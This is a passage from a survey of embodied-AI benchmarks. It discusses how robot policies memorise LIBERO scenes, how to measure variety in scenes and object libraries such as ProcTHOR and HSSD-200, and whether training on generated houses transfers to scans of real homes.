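| SimpleMemVLA | Yin and colleagues | 97.5% | 78.4% |
| FlowMem | Shi and colleagues | not given | 77.3% |
| VLA-Adapter with PAIR | Feng and colleagues | 98.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B after training | Tang and colleagues | 74.4% | 62.2% |

The policy with the highest LIBERO score has the second-lowest LIBERO-Plus score. Among policies that score between 96% and 99% on LIBERO, the score gives almost no indication of how well they will perform in a changed scene.

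SimpleMemVLA handled some changes better than the OpenVLA-OFT version in the earlier table, before its extra training. Success rose from 55.6% to 76.9% with a changed camera, and from 21.7% to 68.4% with a changed starting pose. Not every model shares the improvement on starting poses, as the one that Tang and colleagues trained still lost 36.5 points when the pose changed. SimpleMemVLA also did worse than OpenVLA-OFT on reworded instructions, succeeding 68.6% of the time against 81.0%.

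Yin and colleagues also reported results by difficulty, using five levels that Fei and colleagues had defined by how many of four 2025 models solved each task, from all four at level 1 to none at level 5. SimpleMemVLA, a 2026 policy, succeeded in 90.5% of tasks at level 1 and 56.3% at level 5, so it solved more than half of the tasks that none of the older models had solved. Because the levels are based on those models' results, they don't directly measure how much the scene has changed. Some level 5 tasks may also be impossible, for instance if the camera can't see the target.

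On LIBERO-PRO, moved objects and new tasks remain the hardest conditions. In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) trained a policy that computes an internal plan, in numbers instead of words, before it outputs movements. The table gives averages over the four suites.

| Policy | Source of scores | Restyled objects | Reworded instruction | Moved objects | New task |
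|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Wu and colleagues | 27.6% | 59.0% | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| π0.5 | Zhou and colleagues | 96.0% | 95.8% | 20.8% | 0.75% |
| π0.5 | Wu and colleagues | 86.0% | 94.5% | 26.8% | 24.8% |
| Continuous Reasoning | Wu and colleagues | 84.6% | 94.9% | 39.3% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B after training | Tang and colleagues | 60.2% | 73.3% | 57.5% | 57.4% |

Wu and colleagues explain that the two left-hand conditions are easier because a policy that replays a memorised movement can still succeed when only the object's colour or the wording has changed, but fails when the movement has to change. The results for π0.5 fit this explanation closely. The model that Tang and colleagues trained does worse on the original tasks and with restyled objects, but it loses only about 17 points when the objects move or the task changes.

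The two rows for π0.5 show a success rate on new tasks of 0.75% in one paper and 24.8% in another, a larger difference than the improvement Wu and colleagues report for their own method. The groups may have used different versions of the model or of the tests, so comparisons within one paper are safer than comparisons between papers.

### Whether fixed scenes are to blame

These results show that the policies depended on details of their training scenes, and that LIBERO did not reveal this because it tested them in nearly the same scenes. That is not enough to conclude that fixed scenes make bad tests or that generators should replace them.

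LIBERO's history is evidence against blaming fixed scenes for memorisation, because a generator produced its tasks. If Liu and colleagues had generated a new starting position for every test, the bowl would still have stood in the same 5-centimetre square, and a policy that reached for that square would still have passed. LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus both used stored tasks and still exposed the memorisation, because they changed the overlap between training and testing.

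The standard LIBERO tasks can still serve as a held-out test for an agent that hasn't trained on them. Tang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, on these tasks without training it on them, and it succeeded in 80.6% of episodes at its highest reasoning setting. Unless OpenAI's training data included LIBERO, that score is better evidence of general skill than π0.5's 96.9%, because π0.5 was trained on demonstrations of every task.

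The same researchers also split the benchmark, first training their own model on only the Spatial, Object and Goal suites. It then succeeded in about 72% of episodes in those suites and 39.0% in the Long suite, up from 0.4% before training. The Long tasks are harder, so not all of the 33-point difference is due to their being new. Still, a fixed set with a proper split gave a far more informative result than the usual protocol would have.

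Keeping the test scenes separate isn't enough if they are too similar to the training scenes. CALVIN, another simulated manipulation benchmark, has four fixed environments, and its strictest version trains policies in three and tests them in the fourth. Feng and colleagues report that on this version, VLA-Adapter with PAIR completed an average of 4.53 tasks in each chain of five. The same method reached only 64.2% on LIBERO-Plus. The policy may have learned more from CALVIN's three training environments than from LIBERO, or CALVIN's fourth environment may not differ from the other three in the ways that cause policies to fail. The designer of a fixed test has to choose scenes that differ in those ways, and the designer of a scene generator has to do the same when setting the ranges it samples from.

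The drop in score from one benchmark to the other also doesn't measure memorisation alone. *RoboSeed* cautions that, although ABot-M0 fell from 96.75% to 80.03%, the kinds of change differ in difficulty and number, so the comparison doesn't establish a cause. The way the policies fail, such as by reaching for the place where an object used to be, is stronger evidence of memorisation.

### Which changes make a fair test

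Moving an object is the easiest change to defend as a test of generalisation. The instruction stays the same, the camera shows where the object is, and people don't put bowls back within 5 centimetres of where they found them. The failure is still partly due to the demonstrations, since 50 recordings from one tiny region contain little evidence that the location can vary.

Testing a policy on a new task in a familiar scene is more contentious, because the policy has never seen anyone perform the task. Failing it would be unreasonable if its makers claimed only that it could do the 40 tasks. But vision-language-action models take written instructions so that people can ask for different things, and Zhou and colleagues built the new tasks from objects and actions in the training data. Tang and colleagues achieved 57.4%, so many of these tasks are possible without demonstrations. However, their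 model had the advantage of broad general training, and it takes about 4 seconds to reason before each movement, even on very fast hardware.

Whether camera changes are a fair test depends on the robot's job. Fei and colleagues describe their changes as modest, but some of them move the camera to twice its original distance or swing it round the scene by up to 75 degrees. A household robot that drives up to a table from different sides will face such changes every day, whereas a factory can avoid them by bolting its camera in place.

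Some of the altered instructions are also odd. One rewrite of "push the plate to the front of the stove" begins "propel the flat surface used for holding food", which few people would say to a robot. Yin and colleagues point out that in the other six categories, the official instruction ends with a leftover label such as "table 1". The label might disrupt a policy that is sensitive to the wording of its instructions but would not affect one that ignores them.

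The nonsense instruction and the missing bottle can't count towards a success rate, because the demonstrations taught no correct outcome for either, but they help show why a policy succeeds. An arm that fetches the salad dressing when told "xxx" may only be making a sensible guess, but one that closes its gripper where the camera shows an empty table is not using the image to check that the bottle is there.

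## How to measure the variety of scenes and objects

To build a test from scenes that differ in the ways that make agents fail, a designer has to know how much a collection of scenes varies. The number of scenes is a poor guide, because many scenes can share a floor plan. RoboCasa365 has 2,500 training kitchens but only 50 floor plans, while Matterport3D has 90 scanned buildings, each with its own floor plan.

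### What can differ between scenes

In a new layout, the agent can't reuse an old route. In a larger home, it also has to remember which rooms it has searched.

To handle a new object model, an agent must recognise a familiar kind of object in an unfamiliar shape, such as a chair with one central leg. Deitke and colleagues supplied many models of chairs and far fewer of toilets, forks and CDs, which vary less in appearance. They also randomised the state of some objects, so the same laptop may be open or closed and the same bed clean or dirty.

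New categories are harder for agents, and some agents can't attempt them at all. The navigation agents that Khanna and colleagues trained receive their goal as a number that stands for one of six categories, such as bed or toilet. These agents can't be told to find a kettle, so only agents that accept written requests can be tested on new categories.

When materials change, the agent has to ignore colour and texture. ProcTHOR has 40 wall paints, 122 wall textures and 55 floor materials. New lighting changes shadows and colours throughout the image, but the objects and the route to them stay the same. When objects are in new places, the agent has to look where it wouldn't expect to find them, or reach in a different direction.

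Some changes to a scene are harder for agents than others. In the LIBERO-PRO tests, π0.5 easily handled objects whose appearance had changed, but it usually failed when objects were placed in new positions. Testing an agent on many new textures therefore doesn't show that it can handle new placements, and a single count that combines the two is hard to interpret.

### How often the same object comes back

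Khanna and colleagues counted the objects in several scene collections and the distinct 3D models used to make them. ProcTHOR's 12,000 houses hold an average of 74.7 objects each, or about 896,000 in all. These objects come from 1,547 models, so each model appears about 580 times on average. HSSD-200's 211 houses hold an average of 329.7 objects each, or about 69,600 in all. These come from 18,656 models, so each model appears about 4 times on average. ProcTHOR therefore has about 57 times as many houses as HSSD-200 but a twelfth as many models.

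In the table, the average number of uses comes from the same calculation, and the other columns are Khanna and colleagues' own figures.

| Collection | Scenes | Object models | Objects per scene | Average uses per model | Navigable area per scene | Clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcTHOR | 12,000 | 1,547 | 74.7 | 579 | 67 m² | 5.2 |
| HSSD-200 | 211 | 18,656 | 329.7 | 3.7 | 252 m² | 5.9 |
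| AI2-iTHOR | 120 | 3,748 | 46.2 | 1.5 | 17 m² | 9.6 |
| RoboTHOR | 75 | 652 | 38.4 | 4.4 | 26 m² | 5.8 |
| HM3D (labelled scans) | 181 | 59,269 | 327.5 | 1.0 | 114 m² | 4.0 |
| Matterport3D (scans) | 90 | 50,851 | 565.0 | 1.0 | 328 m² | 2.8 |

The scans score 1.0 because every object in a scan counts as its own model, even if it is one of six identical chairs. The scans do contain varied objects, but these counts overstate the variety.

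Object categories in ProcTHOR also differ widely from the average. ProcTHOR has to reuse each model more often in a category with few models, such as toilets, than in a category with many. Toilets are one of the six goals in the object-navigation challenge that Khanna and colleagues used.

ProcTHOR partly offsets the repetition of object models by varying how they look. The simulator randomises objects' materials in 80% of training episodes and often gives vases, statues and bottles a completely random colour, so the 580 appearances of one model don't all look alike. But the model's shape never changes, so an agent could still learn a modest set of shapes.

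Deitke and colleagues also keep separate object models for testing. If a type of object has more than five models, about two thirds go to the training houses and a sixth each to the validation and test houses. Types with five or fewer may use the same models in all three. For most types, an agent therefore can't pass the test by remembering individual objects.

Even with this separation, the test covers few object models. A sixth of 1,547 is about 260 models, and 1,000 test houses with 75 objects each need 75,000 objects. Leaving aside the scarce types, each test model would appear nearly 300 times on average. Adding test houses would put the same models in more positions without testing how an agent handles any others.

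Repeating objects is useful in training because an agent that sees one armchair against hundreds of backgrounds has a good chance of learning that the background doesn't matter. It might not learn this from seeing the armchair only four times.

### What 100 billion layouts are made of

Deitke and colleagues estimate that ProcTHOR's 16 room specifications can produce over 100 billion layouts. Numbers of this size come from multiplying the number of options for the outer walls, corner cuts, rooms and doors, because every option at one step combines with every option at the next.

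The corner cuts show how quickly the number of combinations grows, and how misleading it can be. A cut is either 1 metre wide and 1 to 5 metres long, or 2 metres wide and 1 to 4 metres long, which makes nine sizes. It can go in any of four corners, so there are 9 × 4 = 36 possible cuts. A ten-room house gets four or five cuts on average, and there are 36⁵, or about 60 million, ways to choose five in sequence.

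Most of those sequences produce duplicate outlines, because the order of the cuts does not matter and a small cut disappears inside a larger one at the same corner. Each corner can end up with only 20 shapes, including no cut. The four corners therefore allow at most 20⁴ = 160,000 outlines for a given starting rectangle, however many cuts the generator makes. Deitke and colleagues may have allowed for such duplicates in their estimate.

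Many of the layouts that remain would look alike to an agent. Shifting a door by 10 centimetres produces a new layout, but the agents that Khanna and colleagues trained move in steps of 25 centimetres and turn by 30 degrees, so the same actions would usually take them through the door in either position.

Counts of object combinations have a similar weakness. ProcTHOR's 18 asset groups have about 20 million versions. In the earlier example of a television corner with four pieces and 30 models for each, the 810,000 versions use only 4 × 30 = 120 models. An agent that can recognise each model separately doesn't need to see every combination.

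### Floor area and clutter

Navigable area is the floor area that an agent can reach. It indicates how far the agent may have to search, but a large empty hall scores as well as a large furnished flat. The spread matters as much as the average. Deitke and colleagues stress that their houses vary more in size than the hand-built ArchitecTHOR houses do. But when Khanna and colleagues compared Deitke's houses with scans of real buildings, they found a narrow range of sizes, with a sharp peak at the small end.

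Khanna and colleagues conclude that HSSD-200 matches the scans more closely in area than ProcTHOR does. This is true of the overall distribution, but the averages are less clear. The labelled HM3D buildings average 114 square metres, which is closer to ProcTHOR's 67 than to HSSD-200's 252. The average for Matterport3D, which includes large public and commercial spaces, is closer to HSSD-200's.

Floor area also affects how to interpret the object counts. HSSD-200's houses hold more than four times as many objects as ProcTHOR's, but they are nearly four times as large. Per square metre of navigable floor, HSSD-200 has 1.3 objects, ProcTHOR 1.1 and the HM3D scans 2.9. By this calculation, both synthetic collections are much emptier than real homes.

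Researchers usually measure clutter as the area of all surfaces near the navigable floor, divided by the area of that floor. This ratio shows how tightly a robot has to manoeuvre, but not how many objects a scene contains, because walls count as well as furniture and small rooms have a lot of wall for their floor area. AI2-iTHOR's single rooms therefore have the highest clutter in the table, although they contain only 46 objects each, while Matterport3D's scenes have the lowest, with 565 objects each.

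Values may also differ between papers. The survey *Multimodal Perception for Goal-oriented Navigation* gives RoboTHOR a clutter score of 8.2, while the table gives 5.8. The gap is wider for navigation complexity, which compares the length of the walkable path between two points with the straight-line distance. The survey gives RoboTHOR 2.06, far below every collection of scanned buildings except ScanNet, whereas Khanna and colleagues give it 8.1, not far below HM3D's 9.7.

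### Which objects stand together

A home can have the right number of objects in the wrong places, with toasters beside beds. To detect this, Khanna and colleagues chose 28 categories that appear in all the collections they compared. They counted two objects as occurring together if their centres were less than 1 metre apart, then grouped the categories that tended to do so. Finally they paired each group from one collection with its best match in another and scored each pair with the Jaccard index:

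$$J(A, B) = \frac{\text{number of categories in both groups}}{\text{number of categories in either group}}$$

Suppose one collection has a group containing bed, cushion, book and alarm clock, and the other has a group containing bed, cushion and laptop. The groups share two of five categories, so the index is 2/5 = 0.4. The similarity of the two collections is the average index over all the pairs.

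Against the labelled HM3D scans, HSSD-200 scored 0.40 and ProcTHOR scored 0.14. Matterport3D, the other set of scans, scored 0.72, which gives an idea of how a collection of real buildings scores. With Matterport3D as the reference, HSSD-200 scored 0.28, ProcTHOR 0.07 and HM3D only 0.45. The score for a pair of collections can therefore depend heavily on which one is the reference, but HSSD-200 scored higher than ProcTHOR both times.

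A simpler check gave the same order, but with less impressive numbers. It compared the ranking of object pairs in each collection with the ranking in HM3D. The rank correlation, where 1 would mean identical rankings, was 0.219 for HSSD-200 and 0.083 for ProcTHOR. By this measure, HSSD-200 is more realistic than ProcTHOR but not close to the HM3D scans.

The 1-metre rule misses some obvious neighbours. A lamp beside the head of a double bed can be 1.3 metres from the bed's centre, so the two wouldn't count as occurring together. The method also leaves out which way objects face, so a chair with its back to the desk counts the same as one facing it.

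Above all, co-occurrence measures realism and not variety. Ten thousand copies of one typical home could score well.

### How real the images look

Two common scores compare the images that an agent sees in simulation with images of real places. Both first pass every image through a network trained to recognise pictures, which turns it into a list of numbers called features. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) then compares the average and the spread of the features in the two sets:

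$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_a - \mu_b \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_a + \Sigma_b - 2(\Sigma_a \Sigma_b)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ are the average features of the two sets, $\Sigma_a$ and $\Sigma_b$ describe how the features vary within each set, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The result is 0 when the two sets have the same averages and spreads. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) compares the features without summarising each set by its average and spread. Lower values are better for both measures.

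Images from ProcTHOR had an FID of 88.5 when compared with images from HM3D, while those from HSSD-200 had 65.2 and those from Gibson's scans had 18.4. The ranking by KID was the same.

Khanna and colleagues point out that these scores depend on both the scenes and the rendering software. They rendered both synthetic collections in the Habitat simulator with a simple, fast method. ProcTHOR's houses normally run in AI2-THOR, which renders them differently, so the score of 88.5 doesn't describe what an agent sees there. Better rendering could improve the score without any change to the scenes.

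Khanna and colleagues add that the scores don't directly capture whether a scene makes sense as a home. The scores are even less useful for robots that handle objects. Ye and colleagues report that FID correlates only weakly with how realistic the objects' physical behaviour is and whether a robot can grasp them securely. Because FID depends on both the average and the spread of image features, a poor score could mean that the images look artificial, that they are too similar to one another, or both.

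### How much one generator's scenes differ

Recent papers on scene generation try to measure variety directly. *M3DLayout* (2025), a dataset of indoor layouts, uses three measures on samples of 500 scenes. Category entropy shows how evenly the objects fall into categories:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

The entropy of the object categories is $-\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of objects in category $k$. Four categories with 25% of the objects each give 2 bits. If 97% of the objects are chairs and the other three categories have 1% each, the entropy is only 0.24 bits, although the number of categories is the same. Entropy doesn't depend on where the objects are, so shuffling the furniture wouldn't change it.

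*M3DLayout*'s second measure fills part of that gap by comparing the positions of objects of the same category. The third uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to turn a written description of each scene into a list of numbers, then averages the distances between the lists. This measure is only as good as the descriptions, since two different bedrooms both described as "a bedroom with a bed and a desk" would count as identical.

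*SceneDesigner3D* (2026), a system that rearranges rooms, compares three layouts that a method produces for the same room. It records which objects are within 0.6 metres of each other, which rest on top of others, which are close to a wall, and where each of these relations occurs. Moving a bedside table from the bed to the desk counts as a difference, but replacing it with another model in the same spot wouldn't.

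*EnvDreamer* (2026) generates 16 homes from one written description and reports the spread in basic counts. For a two-bedroom student apartment, the homes averaged 4.4 rooms, with a spread of 1.3, and 29 objects, with a spread of 8. These counts don't measure how alike the homes are, since two homes with 29 objects each could be exact copies or have nothing in common. Some of the spread may come from homes that don't fit the description.

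A program that placed furniture at random would do well on most measures of difference, and a program that copied one real flat would do well on co-occurrence. A tester therefore needs at least one measure of each kind.

### Mapping generated and human-made levels together

Justesen and colleagues used maps to compare the human-designed levels of each game with 1,000 levels generated at maximum difficulty. Each level is a grid of tiles, so they turned it into a list of ones and zeros recording whether each type of tile, such as a wall or a gem, was at each position.

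They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the lists vary most, and kept the top two to give every level a position on a two-dimensional map. A clustering program grouped levels that lay close together and marked isolated ones as outliers.

The maps show that the number of possible levels is a poor measure of variety. The generators can produce between about $10^8$ and $10^{24}$ levels, depending on the difficulty, yet Zelda's 1,000 levels formed a single cluster, and so did Boulderdash's. Solarfox's levels formed three clusters: those with green gems, those with blue gems and those with both. The human designers had never mixed the colours. Frogs had 19 clusters, because changing a row from road to river alters a whole line of tiles.

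The number of clusters doesn't measure variety either, since one cluster can contain very different mazes. The maps are more useful for checking overlap. In Boulderdash, they showed a mismatch between generated and human-designed levels, which nobody could have learned from the number $10^{24}$.

Overlap on a map doesn't guarantee that an agent will succeed, as the failures on the four more typical Frogs levels showed. A two-dimensional map can't capture everything that matters in a level. Comparing tiles position by position can also exaggerate differences, since shifting an entire maze one tile to the right would change much of the list of tiles but leave the puzzle almost the same.

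### Objects shared between training and test

Two benchmarks with different scenes can draw on the same library of object models, as ProcTHOR and AI2-iTHOR do. Khanna and colleagues trained object-navigation agents on three collections of synthetic scenes and tested each agent on all three. The table gives success rates on validation scenes.

| Trained on | AI2-iTHOR rooms | ProcTHOR houses | HSSD-200 houses |
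|---|---|---|---|
| AI2-iTHOR (64 rooms) | 78.1% | 29.8% | 13.4% |
| ProcTHOR (10,000 houses) | 67.0% | 80.7% | 31.5% |
| HSSD-200 (122 houses) | 27.5% | 9.6% | 54.8% |

Khanna and colleagues attribute the relatively good transfer between AI2-iTHOR and ProcTHOR to their shared objects. The ProcTHOR agent's 67.0% success rate in AI2-iTHOR is weak evidence for this alone, because that agent had far more training scenes than the others and single rooms are easy to search. Transfer in the other direction is more convincing, because an agent trained in only 64 single rooms from AI2-iTHOR succeeded three times as often in ProcTHOR's houses as one trained in 122 full houses from HSSD-200.

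AI2-iTHOR and ProcTHOR also share materials, and ProcTHOR's rules for small objects follow what AI2-THOR's artists usually did, so the objects may not explain the whole advantage. Refurnishing the AI2-iTHOR rooms with unfamiliar object models and retesting the same agents would separate the effect of the objects from the other causes.

Deitke and colleagues report that an agent trained only on ProcTHOR succeeded in 75.7% of AI2-iTHOR test episodes, compared with 68.4% for an earlier agent trained on AI2-iTHOR itself. This zero-shot result is good evidence that the agent could handle new arrangements, but weaker evidence that it could handle new objects, because the two sets of scenes share an object library.

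Some overlap is realistic, because real homes contain the same mass-produced furniture. It becomes a problem when a tester reports success with familiar object models as success with new ones. Comparing the lists of models before the test would reveal the overlap and let the tester decide which objects to hold out.

### Object collections in 2025 and 2026

Object libraries have become much larger since ProcTHOR. Kim and colleagues put about 130,000 models in MolmoSpaces, covering nearly 2,800 categories. About 1,600 come from the AI2-THOR family and the other 129,000 from Objaverse. They started from 625,000 Objaverse models that GPT-4o, a language model that can interpret images, had labelled with a category, a likely size and a likely mass. They removed models that contained several objects, had poor textures, had an implausible size, or looked different in different renderers.

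The table compares MolmoSpaces with two earlier simulators, using Kim and colleagues' counts, and with newer collections that Ye and colleagues list.

| Collection | Year | Objects | Categories | Notable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 2024 | 2,509 | 153 | Kitchen scenes |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 2024 | 9,318 | 1,949 | Homes, shops and offices |
| Digital Twin Catalog (DTC) | 2025 | 2,000 | 40 | Detailed scans of real objects |
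| PhysXNet | 2025 | 26,000 | not given | Joints, mass, material and friction |
| MetaScenes | 2025 | 15,400 | not given | 706 automatically built scenes |
| MolmoSpaces | 2026 | 130,000 | 2,800 | More than 230,000 scenes |
| ManiTwin | 2026 | over 100,000 | not given | Information for handling objects |
| SAGE-10K | 2026 | 565,000 | not given | 10,000 scenes built by AI agents |

The totals don't all measure the same thing. SAGE-10K's 565,000 objects average 56 or 57 per scene, so the figure may count every object placed in a scene, which would make it comparable to ProcTHOR's 896,400 rather than its 1,547. A large total can also include many objects that a given test can't use. Only about 48,000 of MolmoSpaces' 130,000 models have verified grasps (ways for a gripper to take hold), so a test of picking things up can draw only on those.

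The number of models per category matters too. BEHAVIOR-1K has many categories but averages fewer than five models in each, compared with about 46 in MolmoSpaces and 40 in HSSD-200. A collection with many categories is suited to testing whether a robot recognises many kinds of object, but it needs many models of mugs to test whether the robot can recognise any mug.

Scenes can use even a huge object library unevenly. According to Kim and colleagues' breakdown, each of the 110,000 scenes they made with the extended Holodeck contains about 73 objects from the AI2-THOR family and 77 from Objaverse. The AI2-THOR family has only 1,600 models for roughly 8 million placements, so each model appears about 5,000 times on average, compared with about 66 times for each Objaverse model. If a tester picked target objects at random from these scenes, nearly half would come from the same small library that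 ProcTHOR uses. Kim and colleagues reduce this problem in their benchmark by balancing the episodes across categories and individual models.

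## Whether results on generated scenes carry over to real homes

Few research groups can test robots in many real homes, so much of the evidence on this question comes from scans of real buildings. A scan keeps a real home's floor plan and furniture, but the robot in it is still simulated, and nobody walks past or moves a chair. In the older studies, researchers trained navigation agents in generated houses and tested them in scans. Since 2025, researchers who work with robot arms have more often compared simulated and real scores for the same policies.

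### From 10 to 10,000 generated houses

Deitke and colleagues trained four copies of an object-navigation agent on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 ProcTHOR houses respectively. They trained each copy until it succeeded in 80% of its training episodes, so all four did equally well in the houses they had practised in. They then tested the copies, with no further training, in three artist-built collections and in HM3D's scans. The table gives the success rates.

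| Training houses | AI2-iTHOR rooms | RoboTHOR apartments | ArchitecTHOR houses | HM3D scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28.7% | 8.5% | 11.3% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 42.0% | 20.9% | 18.6% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 | 53.0% | 33.1% | 17.2% | 4.65% |
| 10,000 | 64.9% | 44.5% | 27.0% | 9.7% |

In AI2-iTHOR and RoboTHOR, every tenfold increase in training houses added 11 to 13 percentage points. The generalisation gap in AI2-iTHOR fell from 51 points (80 − 28.7) to 15 (80 − 64.9). In the scans it fell only from 78 points to 70, and the agent trained on 100 houses did slightly better than the one trained on 10,000. The dip at 1,000 houses is probably chance, since extra houses are unlikely to do harm, but the scan results provide no evidence that training on more than 100 houses helps.

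The gains were largest where the test scenes had most in common with the training houses. AI2-iTHOR shares its objects and materials with ProcTHOR, and all three artist-built collections run in the AI2-THOR simulator. The scans have different objects, floor plans and visual appearance. ArchitecTHOR's houses, which artists designed to resemble real homes, fall between AI2-iTHOR and the scans.

The main ProcTHOR agent, whose training also included random changes of material, also did poorly on scans. It succeeded in 9.0% of HM3D episodes zero-shot, and a version with larger networks succeeded in 13.2%. After further training in HM3D's training scans, the larger version reached 54.4%. A rival entry in the 2022 Habitat challenge had a similar success rate of 54.0% but took less direct routes, with an SPL of 0.27 against the larger ProcTHOR agent's 0.318.

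Transfer also varied by task, even within the AI2-THOR family. The ProcTHOR agent succeeded zero-shot in 37.9% of attempts at moving an object to a given point with a robotic arm, compared with 29.2% for an earlier method trained on that benchmark. On a task that involves putting a disturbed room back in order, it scored 3.8%, compared with 7.1% for an earlier agent.

### Hand-made houses against generated ones

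The weak results in scans might mean that the agents needed still more generated houses, or that they needed houses more like real ones. Khanna and colleagues compared these explanations by training the same agent on ProcTHOR's generated houses and on the hand-made houses of HSSD-200.

Every agent used the same network, which received colour images and the robot's position. The researchers created 1,000 practice episodes per house and trained each agent until its scores stopped improving. They repeated the main experiments three times. To separate the effect of the number of houses from that of their quality, they also drew sets of 60 and 122 ProcTHOR houses with the same spread of floor areas as 60 and 122 HSSD houses. The last row of the table shows agents trained on scans from the same collection as the test scans.

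| Training scenes | Success in HM3D scans | Success in Matterport3D scans |
|---|---|---|
| 60 generated houses | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| 122 generated houses | 9.3% | 5.5% |
| 10,000 generated houses | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| 60 hand-made houses | 17.4% | 12.4% |
| 122 hand-made houses | 19.2% | 14.4% |
| Scans from the same collection | 48.1% | 32.1% |

Agents trained on 60 hand-made houses did better on scans of real homes than agents trained on 10,000 generated ones. On HM3D, agents trained on 122 hand-made houses scored 6.6 points higher than those trained on 10,000 generated houses. That difference is about six times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Increasing the number of generated houses from 60 to 10,000 added only 4.4 points.

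Khanna and colleagues conclude that increasing the scale of a dataset soon stops helping, and that realism then becomes the limiting factor. The first claim is well supported for ProcTHOR, but the second is harder to establish because ProcTHOR and HSSD-200 differ in more than realism. HSSD-200 has about twelve times as many object models, and its houses hold more furniture, so agents may have gained as much from the variety of objects as from lifelike arrangements. Putting HSSD-200's furniture into ProcTHOR's layouts would help to separate these two effects.

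The advantage also disappeared after the agents trained further on scans from HM3D, the target collection. The HSSD agent then succeeded in 48.2% of episodes and the ProcTHOR agent in 48.3%. An agent trained only on HM3D's scans reached 48.1%, so neither synthetic collection noticeably raised the final success rate. Khanna and colleagues also tested only one task, navigation, and one type of agent, which learns by reinforcement to turn images directly into movements. A robot that has to open drawers might depend on quite different features of its training houses.

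The ProcTHOR and HSSD experiments used small networks from the first half of the 2020s, so their success rates don't show what current agents can do in an unfamiliar home.

### How the choice of test scenes changes the ranking

Khanna and colleagues designed their experiment to compare training scenes, but they tested each agent in several scene collections, so their results also show how much a ranking depends on the test scenes.

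As the earlier table showed, each agent did better than the other in the kind of synthetic house it was trained on. In ProcTHOR's houses, the ProcTHOR agent scored 80.7% and the HSSD agent 9.6%. In HSSD's houses, the HSSD agent scored 54.8% and the ProcTHOR agent 31.5%. The HSSD agent did better in the HM3D scans, which neither agent was trained on.

Results in the ProcTHOR houses are not a good guide to results in the HM3D scans, even when the agent trained on ProcTHOR is excluded. In the ProcTHOR houses, the agent trained on AI2-iTHOR rooms succeeded in 29.8% of episodes and the one trained on HSSD in 9.6%. In the scans, they succeeded in 6.2% and 19.2%. The AI2-iTHOR agent probably did better in the ProcTHOR houses because they share furniture with the rooms it trained on.

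The HSSD houses pass the same check. Of the two agents trained elsewhere, the ProcTHOR agent beat the AI2-iTHOR agent by 31.5% to 13.4% in these houses, and it was also ahead in both collections of scans. One pair of agents doesn't establish that hand-made houses rank agents correctly in general. The failure of the ProcTHOR houses is more informative, because it shows that testing on 1,000 held-out scenes from a generator can put two agents in the wrong order by a wide margin.

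### Realistic layouts and matched difficulty in 2026

In October 2026, *SceneBloom* returned to the question of scale and realism with a different kind of agent. This agent builds a map as it moves and marks the objects it recognises, and a learned component chooses where to search next. The researchers trained only that component, using 40, 80 or 120 houses from each of four sources:

- Real scans: buildings from HM3D's training set.
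- SceneBloom: generated houses with layouts based on an image generator's pictures.
- Randomised: the same SceneBloom houses with the floor furniture in random positions.
- Agent-planned: houses in which a language model chose every position.

They tested the results in 1,000 episodes in 36 other HM3D buildings, with three training runs for each entry in the table.

| Training source | 40 houses | 80 houses | 120 houses |
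|---|---|---|---|
| Real scans | 33.7% | 32.5% | 32.9% |
| Randomised | 32.5% | 32.7% | 33.5% |
| Agent-planned | 34.0% | 34.1% | 34.4% |
| SceneBloom | 34.7% | 35.6% | 35.6% |

With the search component untrained, the agent succeeded in 29.7% of episodes, because its mapping and object recognition don't depend on that component. Training the component could therefore make only a modest difference, and the largest gain was about 6 points. The source of the houses mattered more than their number. Tripling the number of SceneBloom houses added 0.9 points, while the average difference between SceneBloom houses and their randomised versions was 2.4 points.

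The randomised houses contained the same objects as the originals, so this comparison isolates the effect of arrangement much better than the HSSD experiment did. However, random placement often blocked part of the floor. The largest connected walkable area covered 86.7% of the total in the randomised houses, compared with 98.4% in the originals. Some of the 2.4-point difference may therefore come from blocked routes rather than odd arrangements.

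More surprisingly, training in the generated houses worked better than training in real scans from the same collection as the test, even though the generated houses were less faithful to real homes. The researchers point to how training episodes ended. The agent decided it had finished in 91.9% of episodes in SceneBloom houses but only 75.0% in the scans, and the rest ran out of time. The generated houses therefore gave it more complete searches to learn from.

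In a second experiment, the researchers took an existing policy that accepts written object names and trained it briefly on additional scenes. They tested it on 864 episodes in scans with object categories that were new to it. Extra training in SceneBloom rooms raised success from 48.26% to 48.57%, a difference of fewer than three episodes. Extra training in real scans lowered it to 47.57%.

After a full turn on the spot, the agent still could not see the goal in 58.9% of episodes in the scans, compared with only 0.8% in SceneBloom's single rooms. The researchers then made the rooms harder by adding a row of tall wardrobes to each, which raised the share to 16.4%, and success in the scans rose to 49.50%. Randomising the other furniture around the same wardrobes hid the goal slightly more often, but success in the scans was only 48.34%. Harder rooms seem to have helped only when their furniture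 was arranged plausibly, though the total improvement over the original policy was about eleven episodes.

The improvement was larger after the researchers removed episodes with faulty labels, such as a mirror labelled as a picture. On the remaining 631 episodes, the policy trained with wardrobes scored 51.45% and the original policy scored 49.45%. The researchers also found that 86 of the 864 episodes had no correctly labelled goal. An agent that always found the requested object could therefore have scored only about 90% on the full test, so scans of real homes also need checking before they can serve as a standard for generated ones.

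### Variations on one real home

The navigation scores discussed so far all come from simulation. *Phone2Proc*, by Deitke, Hendrix and colleagues, used a physical robot in real rooms. Its generator produces many variations of the one home where the robot will work, whereas ProcTHOR builds houses unrelated to any particular home.

A person walks through the home with an iPhone or iPad, which takes a few minutes even in a large apartment. Apple's scanning software records the walls, doors, windows and the positions of 16 types of large object, such as beds and fridges. It doesn't record small objects, colours or lighting. ProcTHOR's software then rebuilds the home, replacing each large object with a random model of the same type and similar size, and adding random small objects, floor clutter, lights and materials. Generating 1,000 versions this way takes about an hour on a machine with eight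 graphics cards.

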